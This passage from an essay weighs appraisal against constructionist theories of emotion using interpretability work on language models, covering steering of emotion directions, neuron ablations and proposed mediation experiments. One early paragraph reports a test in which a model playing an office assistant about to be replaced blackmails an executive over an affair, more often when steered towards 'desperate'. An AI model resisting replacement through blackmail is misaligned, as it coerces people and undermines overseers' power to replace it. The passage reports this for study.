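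Sofroniew and colleagues also tested whether the directions affect behaviour. They had the model choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64, and used its choices to calculate a score for each activity, as in chess rankings. Steering with "blissful" while the model processed an activity raised the activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303.

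In another test, the model played an office assistant that was about to be replaced and had found out about an executive's affair. An early version of the model used blackmail in 22 per cent of runs. Steering towards "desperate" raised the rate to 72 per cent, and steering away from it lowered the rate to zero. Steering towards "happy" and towards "sad" both reduced blackmail, so pleasantness alone can't explain the effects.

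An appraisal theorist might point out that desperation is more urgent than sadness and includes a sense that something can still be done. A constructionist might say that the category "desperate" brings with it a repertoire of remembered behaviour. The experiment can't decide between these explanations because it started from emotion words and did not measure appraisals.

Averaging a model's internal activity over 1,200 stories produces a single direction for each emotion word, whether or not the stories share a common core. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) says that such uniform representations fit poorly with the variable brain patterns researchers find in people, but the averaging may have produced the uniformity. Clark-Polner, Johnson and Barrett made the same objection to averaged brain patterns. A fairer comparison would test whether a direction built from stories about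 anger at a thief also detects anger at a broken printer.

### Learning from words alone or pictures alone

An older experiment used a language model to support the constructionist side. In *Language-Specific Representation of Emotion-Concept Knowledge Causally Supports Emotion Inference*, Li, Su, Lindquist and colleagues (2023) studied RoBERTa, a model that learned by filling in missing words. The model had to decide whether Reddit comments expressed each of 27 emotions, and its accuracy ranged from 68 per cent for realization to 96 per cent for gratitude.

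People rated the 27 emotion concepts on 14 attributes: pleasantness, arousal, resemblance to each of six facial expressions, and six appraisals. The researchers compared these ratings with the activity of each of the model's 36,864 units when the model was set up to detect each emotion. Setting the units most closely related to an attribute to zero reduced accuracy more than doing the same to an equal number of random units, and the difference was largest with 4,000 units. The difference was detectable for 12 of the 14 attributes, all except resemblance to a disgusted face and the appraisal of relevance to oneself.

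Random units are a lenient comparison. The researchers selected the other units because their activity differed between emotions, and silencing any such units would probably do more harm than silencing random ones. A fairer comparison would use units whose activity differs just as much between emotions but does not follow any of the 14 attributes.

Li and colleagues conclude that knowledge from language is sufficient, at least in principle, to tell emotions apart. That is reasonable for inferring emotions from text, but it does not show that people need language to tell their own emotions apart, since they may have other ways. The experiment is also not evidence for concepts over appraisals, because several of the attributes that mattered were appraisals. Li and colleagues also say that their results cannot show whether emotional feelings are rooted in language.

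Networks that process images can test what can be learned about emotion without training on sentences. In 2019, Philip Kragel and his colleagues retrained an object-recognition network to sort pictures into 20 emotion categories. People had supplied the labels, so the network's success showed that pictures contain enough visual information to predict the emotion words people choose for them. The experiment could not show whether the distinctions between these categories would arise without such words.

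*Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks* comes closer. When a network that had learned only to name objects was shown emotional photographs, some units in every layer responded selectively to emotional content. Strengthening these units improved emotion recognition, and disabling them impaired it. A network with random connections had no such units, so they came from learning about objects.

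This shows that a system can acquire some sensitivity to emotional content without emotion labels. But researchers usually classify such photographs by how pleasant and arousing people find them, and constructionists already expect those differences to exist without emotion concepts. A network that can identify snakes and puppies also has most of the information needed to separate unpleasant pictures from pleasant ones.

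### A mediation test with invented numbers

A mediation test measures how much of one variable's effect on another passes through a third. Researchers could use it to check whether a model's anger signal depends on its appraisal of agency, or the reverse.

Suppose a model reads that Tom's bicycle has been crushed by a falling branch. In a second version, a neighbour has reversed over it while looking at her phone. The change raises the model's anger signal by 10 units and its signal for other-agency by 8. The researcher now runs the second version again but holds the agency signal at its value from the first. If *d* is the agency direction, with a length of one, the calculation is:

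new activations = old activations + (agency in the branch version − agency now) × *d*

Here that means subtracting 8 units of *d*. If anger then rises by 3 units instead of 10, 7 of those units depend on agency. The other 3 might depend on the broken rule about phones.

In the reverse test, researchers hold the anger signal at its value from the branch version and measure how much agency rises. Together, the two tests have four simple outcomes.

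| Rise in anger with agency held fixed | Rise in agency with anger held fixed | What the result resembles |
|---|---|---|
| 3 instead of 10 | 8, as before | a causal appraisal theory, in which blame leads to anger |
| 10, as before | 2 instead of 8 | a constructionist theory in which categorizing the event as anger produces the blame |
| 3 instead of 10 | 2 instead of 8 | both theories |
| 10, as before | 8, as before | neither, since the text affects each signal separately |

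If each signal depends on the other, a constructionist can explain this by operations that constrain one another, and Scherer can explain it by checks that repeat. A constitutive appraisal theorist can say that blame is part of anger, so neither should change without the other. Constructionists who count agency as conceptual knowledge could also accept the result in the top row. Only constructionists who give emotion categories the leading role would have to expect a different result.

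The researcher must use the same layers in both tests, because information in these models flows only from lower layers to higher ones. If the researcher fixed agency in layer 5 and measured anger in layer 10, but then fixed anger in layer 10 and measured agency in layer 5, agency could not change in the second test. The result would look like support for appraisal theory whatever the model had learned. Each test should therefore fix one signal in layers 5 to 9, at every token, and measure the other in layer 10. If the signal were fixed only in layer 5, later layers could recompute it from the text.

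Overlapping directions could also produce a false result. If the agency and anger directions have an overlap of 0.5, where 1 means identical, subtracting 8 units of agency also subtracts 4 units of anger. Up to 4 of the 7 units lost could then come from the overlap alone. The researcher can check for this by using only the part of each direction that is at right angles to the other, although this may also remove some real information. Subtracting the same amount along random directions would show how much of the loss comes from interference in general.

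Finally, the effect of one appraisal may depend on the others. To test this, the researcher could return to the branch version and raise only the agency signal by 8 units. If anger rises by 7, agency has the same effect in both stories. If anger rises by only 2, agency matters mainly in combination with something else, such as carelessness. That second result would be consistent with appraisal theory, in which the pattern of appraisals determines the emotion.

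Tak and colleagues did something like the first half of this test when they changed appraisals in a model and recorded the resulting emotion label. They also steered the model with emotion directions, but measured only the emotion labels and not the appraisals, so the influence of emotion on appraisal remains untested in their model.

### What the model learned from people

Even a clear result in the top row would be weak evidence about how human emotions arise. People often write sentences such as "It was his fault, and I was furious." A model that predicts such text well will learn that blame goes with anger, and it may learn to predict anger from blame. The same problem arose in Skerry and Saxe's study of story readers.

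People would write these sentences whether appraisals cause their emotions or concepts help to construct them. Suppose the probability of finding that a model's anger signal depends on its agency signal is 0.8 if an appraisal theory is true of people and 0.75 if a constructionist theory is. The finding would then favour the appraisal theory by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.07, however carefully researchers measured it. The same experiment could give overwhelming evidence about the model, because it tests which of the model's signals depends on the other.

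The same problem affects the constructionist side. Sofroniew and colleagues write that Claude has learned concepts of emotion from culture and language, which they compare in some respects with the theory of constructed emotion. But a language model has no other way to learn about emotion, so the fact that it learned these concepts from words can't show that people learn theirs the same way.

It is also often unclear whose emotion a signal represents. A novelist can write a terrified character without being terrified, and a model has to keep track of everyone in a conversation. Sofroniew and colleagues found one set of directions for the current speaker's emotion and a different set for the other speaker's. Both sets worked for the user, the assistant and invented people. In the painkiller example, the "terrified" signal rose while the user expressed delight, so it reflected the danger rather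 than what the user claimed to feel.

The researchers also looked for a signal that tracked a character's emotion throughout a conversation, even while the character was hiding it or talking about something else. A probe identified hidden emotions from 15 options with 76 per cent accuracy, against 7 per cent by chance. But in ordinary documents, the passages with the strongest signals had little to do with emotion. The probe had probably learned quirks of its training conversations, so its accuracy is not good evidence of a lasting emotional state. The model may still store such a state in a form that the probe missed, or retrieve the relevant information from earlier text when needed.

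Sofroniew and colleagues treat their results as evidence that representations of emotion concepts influence what the model does, and leave open whether it experiences anything. Comparing appraisal and constructionist theories does not require answering that question.

A more serious problem for the comparison is that a language model has no body, so it has no heart rate or breathing for core affect to represent. Its pleasantness direction may represent what people write about good and bad feelings, which is closer to conceptual knowledge than to core affect. The comparison with appraisal theory has a similar problem, because in causal versions of the theory, appraisals change the body and prepare it for action. A language model can therefore resemble at most the part of either theory that concerns evaluating and categorizing events.

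*Emergent Communication for Co-constructed Emotion Between Embodied Agents via Collective Predictive Coding* (2026) starts from the theory of constructed emotion and describes two agents with simulated bodies. Each agent has continuous core affect, and their emotion categories change as they exchange symbols. Such a system can show whether the constructionist account works as a mechanism. But it can't show that people have core affect or categorize it, because the researchers built both into the agents. A useful comparison would be agents with the same simulated bodies but with appraisal checks instead of shared categories. Researchers could then test which agents behave more like people in situations that neither team had used to design them.

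### Training a model without emotion words

Because researchers can control a model's training data, they could test Lindquist and colleagues' claim that people need the word "anger" to learn the category. They could train one model on ordinary text and another on the same text without emotion words, then have both predict what characters do next in stories that never name an emotion. In some stories a character would face an obstacle that they can influence, and in others a threat that they can't.

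If the second model still predicted that characters push back in one case and withdraw in the other, the word "anger" would not be necessary to learn that difference from text. The researchers could also look for a direction that groups varied instances of anger, such as anger at a thief, a referee and a printer. If that direction existed without the word, something else in the text must have linked the instances.

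Removing the words is difficult. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) tested probes for concepts, including envy, on text that did not name them, and filtered out the names by searching for stems such as "jealous" and "env". Taken literally, "env" would also exclude text containing "envelope" or "environment", while a sentence about a man who could not stand his sister's success would pass. A filter for anger would have to catch "saw red" and "lost it" as well as every translation. Even a thorough filter might not be enough, because *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) shows that models can sometimes reproduce passages that researchers have removed from the training data. The researchers in our experiment would therefore have to test what the model has learned about anger rather than assume that the filter worked.

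Removing a word also does not remove the influence of the writers' concept on the rest of the text. A novelist who thinks of a scene as angry will include the clenched jaw, the slammed door and the unanswered calls. The second model could learn from these patterns that the actions belong together. A constructionist could say that the model had recovered the writers' concept of anger from the patterns, so its success would be evidence against the need for the word but not the concept.

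If the second model failed, researchers would need a control for that result too, because removing the emotion words would also have removed a great deal of ordinary text. They should train a third model on text without an equally common set of words, such as those for tools and furniture. If only the model without emotion words did badly on the stories, that would support the claim that words help a learner form emotion categories, though just for a learner that has nothing but text. A child can also learn from faces, voices and its own body.

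Researchers could instead remove the concepts after training, which is closer to what happens in semantic dementia. They would ablate the directions for anger, fear and related emotions in an ordinary model, leave those for pleasantness and arousal intact, and give it the same stories. If the model could still predict whether a character would push back or withdraw, those predictions would not depend on the ablated directions. But it could still be using a representation of anger that the probes had missed, so the researchers would first have to show that it could no longer name or explain the emotions.

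To learn about people, researchers would have to test the results in people. They could use a language model to find pairs of stories in which its agency and anger signals diverge, then measure brain activity and bodily responses in people who face similar events. They could also build encoding models from the network's activations, with and without the agency direction, which would serve as a precise measure of agency. If including it improved predictions of both brain activity and the bodily response, even among events that people called equally angering, the result would be evidence about people, because the test depends on how they respond.
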